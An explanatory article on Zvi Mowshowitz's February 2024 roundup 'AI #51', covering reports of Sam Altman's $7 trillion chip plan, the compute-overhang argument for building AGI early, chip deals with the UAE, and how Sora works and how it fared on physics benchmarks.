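# "AI #51: Altman's Ambition": the $7 trillion chip plan, Sora and Gemini 1.5

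## What was AI #51, and what did the $7 trillion refer to?

"AI #51: Altman's Ambition" is a mid-February 2024 issue of the weekly AI news roundup that American writer Zvi Mowshowitz publishes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The title refers to press reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, wanted as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of computer chips. In the same week, Google announced Gemini 1.5, an AI model that could take in far longer documents than earlier models, and OpenAI showed Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video.

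The notes to *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduce Mowshowitz as an "information hyperprocessor". He does most of that processing in the roundup. Each issue collects dozens of items from the week, often with long quotations, and Mowshowitz comments directly beneath them. Many headings recur from week to week, including "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" for practical uses, "The Quest for Sane Regulation" for policy, and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone" for those who doubt the danger. Mowshowitz believes the danger is real, and the roundup is as much opinion as news. He moves subjects that outgrow it into separate posts. For example, *AI #117*, a 2025 issue written under his first name, Zvi, links to separate pieces from earlier that week, including one about an American deal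 to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

### The order of events

In January 2024, before the $7 trillion figure became public, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was seeking billions of dollars for a network of chip factories. He believed the industry had to act immediately to have enough chips near the end of the decade. The potential partners were the three leading manufacturers: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

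On 7 February Altman posted on X that the world needed more AI infrastructure, including "fab capacity, energy, datacenters, etc", than people were planning to build, and that OpenAI would try to help. The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* recounts that the Wall Street Journal published its story about the $7 trillion the next day. Mowshowitz had already quoted Altman's post in that week's roundup, where he took the offer of help to mean that OpenAI and Altman personally stood to make money. He discussed the Journal's figure in the next issue, AI #51.

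Google announced Gemini 1.5 on Thursday 15 February, and OpenAI announced Sora within hours. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context* (2024), a newsletter sent the next morning, described the day as one "where everything happens at once".

AI #51 came out on or very near the same day. Mowshowitz publishes the roundup on Thursdays, and the preceding issue closed just as Google released Gemini Advanced, a paid chatbot. Willison (2024), a programmer who keeps a daily log of AI news, recorded that release on Thursday 8 February, which puts the next issue on the 15th. Readers picked out and argued over the passages of AI #51 about the chip plan. Mowshowitz's full assessments of Gemini 1.5 and Sora are in separate posts, "The One and a Half Gemini" and "Sora What".

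### Compute, fabs, tokens and transformers

The chip plan and the two models all depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia designs the leading GPUs, and TSMC manufactures them in its chip factories, known as fabs.

How much compute a model needs depends partly on the length of its input. Software splits text into tokens, each a common word or a piece of a longer one. For models that handle pictures, a token can be a small part of an image. The network that processes the tokens is usually a transformer, which relates each token to the others through an operation called attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with each key in the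 input to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a key.

The product QKᵀ is a table with one row and one column for every token. It has a million entries for 1,000 tokens and four million for 2,000, so doubling the input quadruples the work. Many models compare each token only with those before it, which saves about half the table but doesn't change the rate of growth. The rest of a transformer handles each token separately, so its work only doubles when the input does. It accounts for most of the computation on short inputs, but attention accounts for most of it on very long ones. This made it expensive for developers to enlarge the context window, the largest number of tokens a model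 can take into account at once. Google raised that limit with Gemini 1.5.

### What the Journal reported

The Journal reported on 8 February that Altman was in talks with investors, including the UAE government, about a project to increase the world's capacity to make chips and its ability to power AI. In the long extract posted on Slashdot under *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*, "people familiar with the matter" put the cost at several trillion dollars. Only one of these people gave the $7 trillion figure, saying that the project could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

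Altman was pitching a partnership in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies would together put up the money for the chip factories, according to the passage of the Journal's story in HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others*. Existing manufacturers would run the factories, other companies would run the power plants, and OpenAI would commit to being a significant customer. The factories would also sell to others. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* gave these details and named some of the people Altman had met: Sheikh Tahnoun of the UAE, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and representatives of TSMC. Some of the money might be debt. The discussions were preliminary, and accounts differed on who would pay. In the version GZERO Media passed on, Altman wanted to raise the money from Middle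 Eastern investors and have TSMC "build and run" the plants.

The sum looks absurd next to the chip industry of the time. Worldwide chip sales were $527 billion in 2023, and the industry expected them to reach $1 trillion a year by 2030. Sales of chipmaking equipment were about $100 billion. Seven trillion dollars is 13 years of chip sales at the 2023 rate, or 70 years of equipment sales. TSMC spent $32 billion on plant and equipment in 2023, and Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024) puts $7 trillion at 219 times that amount. At 4%, the US government's borrowing rate, the interest alone would have been $280 billion a year, ten times TSMC's profit.

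The number sounded more certain as outlets repeated it. The Journal reported one source's estimate of what a project might require. HITB described talks "to raise as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion" and credited this to several people. Four days after the Journal's story, Daniel (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman "wants to raise up to $7 trillion". By then, most commentary was about Altman asking for the money. Sam Lessin, an investor and former Facebook executive, called the request "showmanship", and Fortune (2024) quoted his remark that when someone seeks trillions "you have to question what has happened to society".

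Mowshowitz began AI #51 in a similar tone, asking what Altman said these projects would cost and answering, "Oh, up to seven trillion dollars. Not a typo." Altman had not given a figure in his post on X, and one reader objected that nobody knew what Altman wanted, only what he chose to tell people. Mowshowitz later allowed for error, writing, "Even scaling back the misunderstandings, this is what ambition looks like." His main complaint, that the plan undercut OpenAI's own reasoning about safety, did not depend on the full $7 trillion.

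Altman responded to the critics on Sunday 11 February without addressing the $7 trillion figure. He posted that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks (newsletters) about why it would fail. Mowshowitz, who publishes one, replied that this was "not The Way in any sense".

### What the sum covered

Within about a week, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, published a correction under the headline "No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips". She wrote that Altman had privately explained the figure as the total that all the participants in such a venture would have to invest over some period of years, including real estate and power for data centres as well as chip manufacturing. She thought that the figure "isn't necessarily crazy" on that reading, and cited Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had just told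 an audience in the UAE that the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four to five years. Huang also joked that $7 trillion would buy "all the GPUs, apparently".

This was also second-hand, and it made Altman look better at a time when people were joking about him. But it fits what he and OpenAI had said publicly. Altman had listed energy and data centres alongside fabs in his post before the Journal's story appeared. The Decoder reported at the time that an OpenAI spokeswoman had also mentioned discussions about infrastructure and supply chains for chips, energy and data centres.

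In September 2024, *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*, by New York Times reporters Metz and Mickle, gave a fuller account based on nine people close to the talks. Altman had begun pitching his plan in late 2023. The UAE would pay for several chip plants, each costing up to $43 billion, which would lower TSMC's production costs. TSMC could then make more chips for Nvidia, and OpenAI and other companies would use them in new data centres. Some of these data centres would be in the UAE, which had spare electricity, while builders in the United States were struggling to get enough.

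The Oman Observer (2024) reprinted the article at greater length, including an account of Altman's visit to TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan soon after he started raising money. He told TSMC executives that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years, 36 chip plants and additional data centres, according to two people briefed on the conversation. One of them said the executives found the idea so absurd that they took to calling him a "podcasting bro". TSMC considered even a few extra plants very risky because of the money they would require.

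The number of plants suggests that the $7 trillion was meant to cover more than chip plants. Thirty-six plants at $43 billion each would cost about $1.5 trillion, a little over a fifth of the total. Even if the price of a plant had doubled during construction, more than half of the money would have been left for data centres, power and land. Commentators in February 2024 had assumed that the whole sum would go into plants. GZERO Media quoted an expert who doubted that the world had enough experienced people to run "the 300 [facilities] that $7 trillion would buy". That number makes sense only if all the money is spent on plants at $20 billion to $30 billion each, the going price according to Tom's Hardware.

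OpenAI disputed the Times account. "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects," said its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois. She granted that a complete build-out of the world's AI infrastructure, by everyone, could cost trillions over several decades, but said OpenAI itself was exploring hundreds of billions. The nine people said Altman proposed a multitrillion-dollar effort and only later scaled it down to hundreds of billions. In both versions, the trillions are a total for many companies and governments over a long time. The versions differ on whether Altman was asking the others to join in spending that total or merely describing it. The nine sources, and the two who knew of the meeting in Taiwan, are hard to dismiss because of one company statement. There is very little evidence that Altman was raising $7 trillion for OpenAI, or for chip factories alone.

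### From chip factories to data centres

Altman dropped the part of the plan that AI #51 was about. By September 2024 OpenAI was trying to win over the US government by offering to build data centres in America first, after officials in Washington had raised security objections to a large role for the UAE. The company had also looked at Japan and Germany. In Tokyo an official laughed on hearing that OpenAI wanted 5 gigawatts of electricity, about a thousand times what an average data centre uses. In Germany OpenAI discussed a North Sea site that would draw 7 gigawatts from offshore wind. Altman then took a study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny" to the White House, in which OpenAI proposed data centres costing $100 billion each, about 20 times as much as the most powerful ones then running. Each would hold 2 million AI chips and use 5 gigawatts.

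Altman still considered compute important. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* (March 2024), he said it would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, a cloud-computing company, announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, according to Stocktwits. By August, Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported, he was again planning to spend "literally trillions". When Fortune (2025) visited the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, that September, a crew of 6,400 was at work. The partners announced five more data-centre complexes in the United States on the same occasion.

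In late October 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about 30 gigawatts of capacity and $1.4 trillion. That is six times the capacity that had made the official in Tokyo laugh. The cost is about $47 billion per gigawatt, compared with $20 billion in the previous year's study, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. Ma (2025) reported that the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could promise $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion. Days later he said it would be over $20 billion for the year and gave 2033 as the date for the spending, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). He also suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves. The AI Corner, a newsletter, summarized another interview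 partly under a heading that said Altman wants $5 trillion after Stargate's $500 billion. The heading is weak evidence, but $5 trillion is the lower end of the Journal's range.

Very little of the money that OpenAI and its partners have promised goes directly into fabs. OpenAI's (2025) blueprint for American infrastructure listed data centres, semiconductor fabs and power plants as separate things to build. The owner of a data centre buys finished chips and runs them. If the fabs are already working at capacity, a bigger order from one buyer mostly raises prices or delays another buyer's order, and the world's supply of compute grows only when a manufacturer decides to build another plant. The manufacturer then takes the risk that demand will fall before the plant has paid for itself. Under the plan that Altman took to Taiwan, the UAE's money would have removed much of that risk for TSMC.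 In the build-out since then, the money has reached the fabs through chip orders, and TSMC and its few rivals still decide how many plants to build.

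## Did the chip plan contradict OpenAI's argument for building AGI soon?

Mowshowitz's main complaint in AI #51 was that Altman had contradicted himself. A year earlier, Altman had argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, would be safer if it were built soon, before the world had large numbers of spare chips. Now he seemed to be trying to get those chips made.

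### The argument of February 2023

Altman made the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay on OpenAI's website. He wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could be slow or fast. He said "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff.

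A slow takeoff is safer because it gives people more time to adapt to the systems and to learn from experience how to control them. The link between an early AGI and a slow takeoff is less obvious. Altman briefly gave two reasons for it: an early AGI seemed "more amenable to coordination", and there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of available chips much larger than AI developers are using. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so if developers work out how to build AGI late, there may already be enough chips to scale it up many times over. If they work it out early, they will already be using most of the chips they can get and will have to wait for manufacturers to make more.

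A late AGI with a slow takeoff would be at least as safe as an early one, since people would have the same time during the takeoff and more time before it. Altman claims only that a slow takeoff becomes less likely after a long wait. Some readers doubted even that. One commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* on the LessWrong forum pointed out that developers in 2023 were far below the limit of what they could spend on chips, so a very early AGI would leave them plenty of room to scale up. Another replied that Altman was probably thinking of a world where work on AGI stops for ten years and people then find that a small cluster of computers, or even a laptop, can run it.

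Hurrying also gives up time before AGI to gain time during the takeoff. A reader in the same discussion quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had reviewed a draft of Altman's essay. Christiano wrote that losing a year now to gain half a year later breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much as a year now. He thought later years were worth more, because safety research becomes more useful as the danger gets closer. But he guessed that faster progress had stopped being helpful at around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, before Altman published his essay.

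### What new fabs do to the argument

An example with invented numbers shows how the chip supply affects how quickly developers could scale up the first AGI. Suppose that the AGI needs one unit of compute, that the world's supply doubles every year, and that the developers can get all of it. If AGI arrives when the world has 2 units, they can double its compute immediately but must wait more than six years to increase it 200 times. If the world already has 200 units, they can do so immediately.

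The case with 2 units changes if new fabs make supply double every six months. If developers are waiting for a good enough algorithm, AGI arrives on the same date as before, but the stock of chips has grown to, say, 20 units by then. If they are waiting for more chips, AGI arrives sooner, when supply reaches the same 2 units.

| Case | Supply when AGI arrives | Possible scale-up at once | Wait until supply reaches 200 units |
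|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 2 units | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| Late AGI | 200 units | 200 times | None |
| Early AGI with new fabs, developers had lacked an algorithm | 20 units | 20 times | 1.7 years |
| Early AGI with new fabs, developers had lacked chips | 2 units | 2 times | 3.3 years |

The new fabs can speed up the takeoff in both cases. If developers had been short of chips, the overhang is no bigger than before, but the hundredfold growth in supply that follows takes half as long. Starting early leads to a slow takeoff only if the chip supply also grows slowly.

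### Alexander's estimate of the chips needed

The blogger Scott Alexander used a rough extrapolation to show why Altman might want so many chips. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost about $100 million to train, and each generation had cost roughly 30 times as much as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would cost about $2.5 billion, GPT-6 $75 billion and GPT-7 $2 trillion. Alexander also estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 1/2,000 of the world's computing capacity for six months. If computing needs grew at the same rate, GPT-5 would take 1/70 of all the computers in the world, GPT-6 half of them, and GPT-7 15 times as many as existed.

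By Alexander's figures, the world's computing capacity was also growing about tenfold every five years. If models came out five years apart, GPT-6 would need only a tenth of the world's computers and GPT-7 a third. But a third is far more than one company could get while its competitors wanted chips too, so someone would have to expand chip manufacturing enormously.

Training costs have risen much more slowly than this. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run, using estimates up to July 2026 from the research organisation Epoch AI. The record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the model before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier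 GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last.

Alexander had allowed for this. He warned that OpenAI might use a name like GPT-6 for a model less than a full generation ahead, and said his numbers were for models as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-3. Training compute has since grown by about one such generation. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times Alexander's figure for GPT-4. The cost has risen less because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

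Developers also use most of their chips for work other than the huge training runs that Alexander had in mind. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Alexander overestimated the cost of a single run, but he was right that developers would want far more chips.

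### Three critics

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, published his criticism the day after the Journal's story. He thought the $7 trillion figure was absurd and predicted that Altman would never raise it. But even one percent of it would nearly double the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment, so he could object to the plan without expecting Altman to raise the full amount. Altman had written that safety and capability often had to advance together, because OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models. Lovely replied that cheaper compute makes AI more capable without necessarily helping anyone understand it better. He acknowledged that Altman might have changed his mind, and asked him to say so if he had.

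Mowshowitz was harsher, writing that "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move." He argued that nobody could credibly claim to be hurrying because of an overhang while trying to multiply the world's investment in chips. He also thought the plan went against OpenAI's non-profit mission.

Alexander wanted as much time as possible to prepare for AI. He expected that without Altman's trillions, ordinary investment would expand the chip supply gradually over decades, with no one company in control, and he preferred that. His view of OpenAI was milder than Mowshowitz's. He believed it was "genuinely interested in safety", but only as far as safety was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

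Mowshowitz overstated the case when he wrote of the "entire justification". The overhang takes up a few words of Altman's essay. Altman put more weight on releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems, so that OpenAI could learn from their use and society could adjust. OpenAI can do that with any number of chips, but the plan did undercut Altman's reason for starting early.

The chip plan also undercut the other half of that reason, which the three critics discussed less. In a note to his essay, Altman called it a gift that AGI would probably take huge amounts of compute, because "the world will know who is working on it". With many more fabs and cheaper chips, more groups could afford to try, and governments would find it harder to keep track of them. One of Alexander's readers thought the chip shortage was one of the last things that might let governments stop the race.

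### Can the argument be rescued?

In the forum threads about the plan, an engineer who worked on AI chips replied that chips don't create an overhang if developers use them as soon as they buy them. The engineer imagined investors ignoring AI for 20 years while the price of compute halved every two or three years. Compute worth $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, and whoever tried to build AGI could do it suddenly and cheaply. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre instead, developers gradually learn what larger models do, and may discover dangers before they have the hardware for something much more powerful.

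Altman's factories seem to have been meant for this kind of use. According to heise online's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*, they were to make only AI chips. Developers have also kept their chips busy since then. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rental prices for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips had begun to soar because there was demand for every available chip, old or new. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the estimated number of tokens that the world's AI chips can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

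But a developer can move a busy chip from one job to another. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for only a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024, so it could have made a promising run several times larger by delaying other experiments. It could also have tried to rent more chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half.

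A finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train. One of Alexander's readers imagined a model that takes 100 million GPUs to train and fewer than 100 to run. As soon as training ended, its developer could run more than a million copies on the same chips. One of the reports listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at once. If one of those models were an AGI, chips already in use for other work could quickly be switched to running it.

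The engineer's reply therefore defends only part of the 2023 argument. If developers use chips as they arrive, they get earlier warnings and leave fewer chips idle. But new fabs still increase the number of chips that a developer could switch to an AGI, and they make supply grow faster afterwards.

Another reader tried to extend the overhang argument to the fabs themselves. If the world builds too few of them now, an AGI could gain power suddenly by building them later, so it might be safer to build them early. There is money to build more. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, says that one year of Nvidia's revenue almost matched what the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment had together spent on research and capital investment over 25 years. The essay calls this a "fab capex" (capital expenditure) overhang.

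Money alone can't produce a fab quickly, though. Construction takes years and needs many specialised engineers, so a shortage of fabs would slow a takeoff unless AGI found a much faster way to build them. The extended argument is also too broad, since it would justify speeding up any technology. One critic argued that if a century of technical and economic progress took place overnight, extremely powerful AI would exist the next day, after the fastest takeoff imaginable. The reader who made the extended argument admitted to perhaps getting "carried away".

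Other defences of the plan don't depend on the overhang. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today may accept more risk to get AI's medical and economic benefits within their lifetimes. One reader thought this explained Altman's behaviour better than bad faith or bias did. Another doubted that most people would accept, say, a 7% chance of extinction to get the benefits slightly sooner. A third suggested that OpenAI could keep a safe lead if it had chips its competitors lacked, but the factories would have sold to others too. Altman himself gave an economic reason. In his post before the Journal's story, he called infrastructure and a resilient supply chain "crucial to economic competitiveness" (quoted in Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race*).

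Helping people alive today and growing the economy may be good reasons to build fabs, but they replace the 2023 argument, because neither depends on Altman's claim that an early AGI leads to a slow takeoff. That claim contradicted the chip plan unless he expected something other than chips to limit the takeoff, and he never said what that would be.

### Chips and data centres in the UAE

Mowshowitz also objected to the location, which he assumed would be the UAE. He wrote that the United States would be "utterly insane" to let Altman build the new fabs there, and he wanted the government to insist at least on "friend-shoring", which means keeping new factories in friendly countries. Altman was on good terms with the UAE at the time. Newman (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* that Altman suggested that week to the country's AI minister that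 the UAE could test AI technologies for the world and later lead on global rules.

Jimmy Goodrich made a more detailed case in *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He was more worried about computers in the Gulf than about fabs, because Chinese researchers might use machines there that American export rules would probably keep out of China. A Saudi university had advertised its powerful supercomputers on a visit to China, and had hosted visiting researchers from Chinese universities with links to the military. G42, an AI company in the UAE, had drawn scrutiny for its apparent ties to China, though it had since reduced some of its investments there.

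Goodrich also doubted that such a rapid expansion made economic sense. It would take skilled people away from existing chipmakers and, if it succeeded, produce a glut of chips. He proposed that OpenAI and other AI companies invest in a large American chip factory together with chipmakers, private investors and the government. The customers' investment would assure the manufacturer that someone would buy the chips. TSMC was already building plants in Germany and Japan on this model, and they were progressing faster than its factory in Arizona.

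The United States has since allowed much of what worried Goodrich. In May 2025 President Trump's administration agreed to large sales of AI chips to the Gulf. The UAE's share is more than 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to De Boer's *Sam Altman Calls Critics of Trump's Middle East AI Chip Deals "Naïve"*. Altman called the deals "extremely smart", according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*. OpenAI was itself working in Abu Dhabi with G42, the firm Goodrich had named, and the investment company MGX on one of the world's largest AI data centres. OpenAI called the project Stargate UAE and planned a capacity of 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026.

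These deals don't conflict with Mowshowitz's demand about fabs, because they cover data centres filled with imported chips. The American government can stop further deliveries if it loses confidence in the UAE. It would have less control over a finished fab, which could keep making chips as long as it could get parts and materials. The difference hardly matters for Goodrich's concern, since researchers can use the computers from abroad no matter where the chips were made.

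### OpenAI and the pace of AI since then

OpenAI has since changed how it describes the arrival of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* summarizes a later blog post in which the company said it expected steady, incremental progress rather than one dramatic breakthrough. This weakens the case for hurrying, because Altman's reason for starting early was to make a sudden jump less likely.

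The company has nonetheless kept adding compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will have a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Altman backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz also wants developers to pace themselves but has argued that modest prudence may not be enough.

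The overhang argument applies to a slowdown too. If developers hold off training larger models but keep adding chips to their data centres, they will have a large stock to use on the next model when the slowdown ends. Altman's 2023 essay contains a possible remedy. He wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. If they all kept to such a limit, they would put the extra chips to use gradually.

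## How did Sora work, and was Mowshowitz right to expect little use for it?

OpenAI announced Sora with sample videos of up to a minute. Mowshowitz assessed it the following week in "Sora What". He found Sora "definitely technically impressive" but thought making video from text needed to improve a lot before it offered much "mundane utility", his term for everyday practical use.

### From noise to video

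Sora was a diffusion transformer, a transformer that OpenAI trained to turn random noise into video. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report OpenAI released with the announcement, outlines the method. One network compresses each training video in width, height and time. OpenAI then cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a short time, and uses them as the transformer's tokens. The transformer learns to predict clean patches from noisy ones. To make a new video, Sora starts with patches of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, then a decoder network turns the result into pixels.

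Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, introduced this design for still images. They mix a clean image x₀ with random noise ε according to the formula

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so that the image gradually disappears. Their network estimates the noise in x_t, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real ε. Sora estimated the clean patches instead, which comes to much the same thing, because anyone who knows x_t and ε can solve the equation for x₀.

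Peebles and Xie also gave the network a label for the category of image they wanted, and used a method called classifier-free guidance to strengthen the label's effect. The network estimates the noise once with the label and once without it. The software subtracts the second estimate from the first, multiplies the difference by s, a number greater than 1, and adds the result to the second estimate. This pushes the image towards the category. Sora took a text prompt instead of a label, but OpenAI didn't say whether Sora used classifier-free guidance.

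Earlier diffusion models for images mostly used an older kind of network, the U-Net. Peebles and Xie showed that a transformer could beat it, and that images got steadily better with more computation, whether from a larger network or smaller patches. William Peebles later helped lead the Sora project at OpenAI.

OpenAI didn't publish Sora's compression rates, but assumed ones can illustrate why video takes so much compute. Suppose a ten-second clip has 24 frames a second, and the first network compresses it by a factor of 8 in both height and width and by a factor of 4 in time.

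| Stage | Width × height × time |
|---|---|
| Original clip | 1280 × 720 pixels × 240 frames |
| After compression | 160 × 90 × 60 |
| After cutting into 2 × 2 patches | 80 × 45 × 60 = 216,000 patches |

If the transformer compares every patch with every other, it makes about 47 billion comparisons per layer. A one-minute clip has six times as many patches and needs 36 times as many comparisons, about 1.7 trillion. The transformer repeats this work at every step of noise removal, and Peebles and Xie used 250 steps when they evaluated their images. But according to OpenAI's launch page, *Sora*, handling many frames together helped a person or object stay the same after going out of view for a moment.

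Most videos on the internet have short or vague descriptions, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for all of Sora's training videos. When a user typed a short prompt, a GPT model expanded it into a similarly detailed caption. OpenAI also kept the training videos in their original shapes and lengths, whereas earlier developers had usually cut them to a standard size, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. A version of the model that OpenAI trained on square crops sometimes left the main subject partly outside the frame. Because Sora uses patches, the software can easily change the size of the output by arranging the starting noise in a wider, taller or longer grid.

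The report doesn't give the model's size, the source of the training videos or the amount of compute. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, thought the training data probably included footage from video-game engines. Mowshowitz presumed that OpenAI had made other innovations it wasn't talking about, but that most of the success came from huge amounts of data and compute. OpenAI showed the effect of compute by comparing samples from early in training with samples made from the same starting noise after four times as much training compute. The later samples are much better. But OpenAI picked the examples and gave no measurements, so the stronger evidence is the earlier work by Peebles and Xie, who scored 12 models of different sizes on a standard measure of image quality.

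### Did Sora simulate the world?

OpenAI concluded from its samples that scaling up video models was "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Nobody had programmed Sora with rules about objects or three-dimensional space, yet scenes usually stayed consistent as the camera moved through them, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora produced footage of the game, controlling both the player and the surroundings.

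The company also admitted failures. Sora mixed up left and right, and in its videos glass didn't shatter properly, objects appeared from nowhere, and someone could bite a cookie without leaving a mark.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said a few days before the announcement that nobody yet knew how to make video like this. Afterwards he insisted that making it didn't mean a model understood the physical world, and that his own approach to AI was better suited to understanding it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, kept pointing out physical errors in the samples. Mowshowitz was impatient with both of them. He cited Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, who replied that people also rely mostly on "folk physics", rough expectations about how things move. One reader of "Sora What" added that folk physics could be good enough for training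 robots, because developers can compare each prediction with what happens and correct the model.

That is a fair defence of an imperfect simulator, but folk physics still has to get ordinary events right. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model versions on films of 66 simple experiments, such as a rubber duck standing in a row of dominoes and stopping the chain. Each model was given the opening of a film and had to generate the next five seconds. The researchers compared the result with the real film, measuring where, when and how much things moved and how closely the pixels matched. On a scale where a second real recording of the same experiment would score 100, Sora scored 10, the lowest of the eight, and the best model scored 29.5.

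The test was somewhat unfair to Sora, which received a single frame, while the top model could use up to three seconds of film. The best score among models given one frame was 22.8. Sora also tended to cut to a new shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which lowered its score regardless of the physics. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, later found that about a third of the prompts were unclear, and some described the experiment wrongly. They rewrote the prompts, removed irrelevant movement from the real films and tested six newer models. Sora 2 improved the most, largely because the camera now moved less, but it rose only from sixth place to fifth.

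In the 2025 test, Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how accurately they followed physics, but eight model versions are too few to rule one out. Sora's clips were the most convincing. In another model's clip, every frame looked good, but when a burning match touched water, a candle appeared from nowhere for it to light.

Video models still struggled to obey basic physics, according to *Phantom* (2026), which proposes a model that tracks physical quantities alongside the picture. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had people judge eight models on 13 separate physical laws, because an overall score can hide a failure on one of them.

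LeCun and Marcus were therefore right about Sora as it was in 2024. But OpenAI's claim was about what larger models would eventually do, and the tests didn't settle that. Motamed and colleagues were optimistic that models could learn much more physics by predicting video. OpenAI reported some progress in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), saying that a missed basketball shot now bounced off the backboard, whereas earlier models might move the ball straight into the hoop.

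### Would anyone want to watch it?

In "Sora What", Mowshowitz predicted that Sora and similar models wouldn't be "anywhere near ready, by 2025, to create actually watchable content", meaning content that anyone sane would want to watch. He was especially doubtful about videos made directly from a prompt and more hopeful about AI tools for changing existing footage.

If "by 2025" means the start of that year, the forecast was about right. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, as a faster version called Sora Turbo. Clips could last up to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had shown in February. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sora is here* (2024) that the model often produced unrealistic physics and had trouble with complex actions over longer periods.

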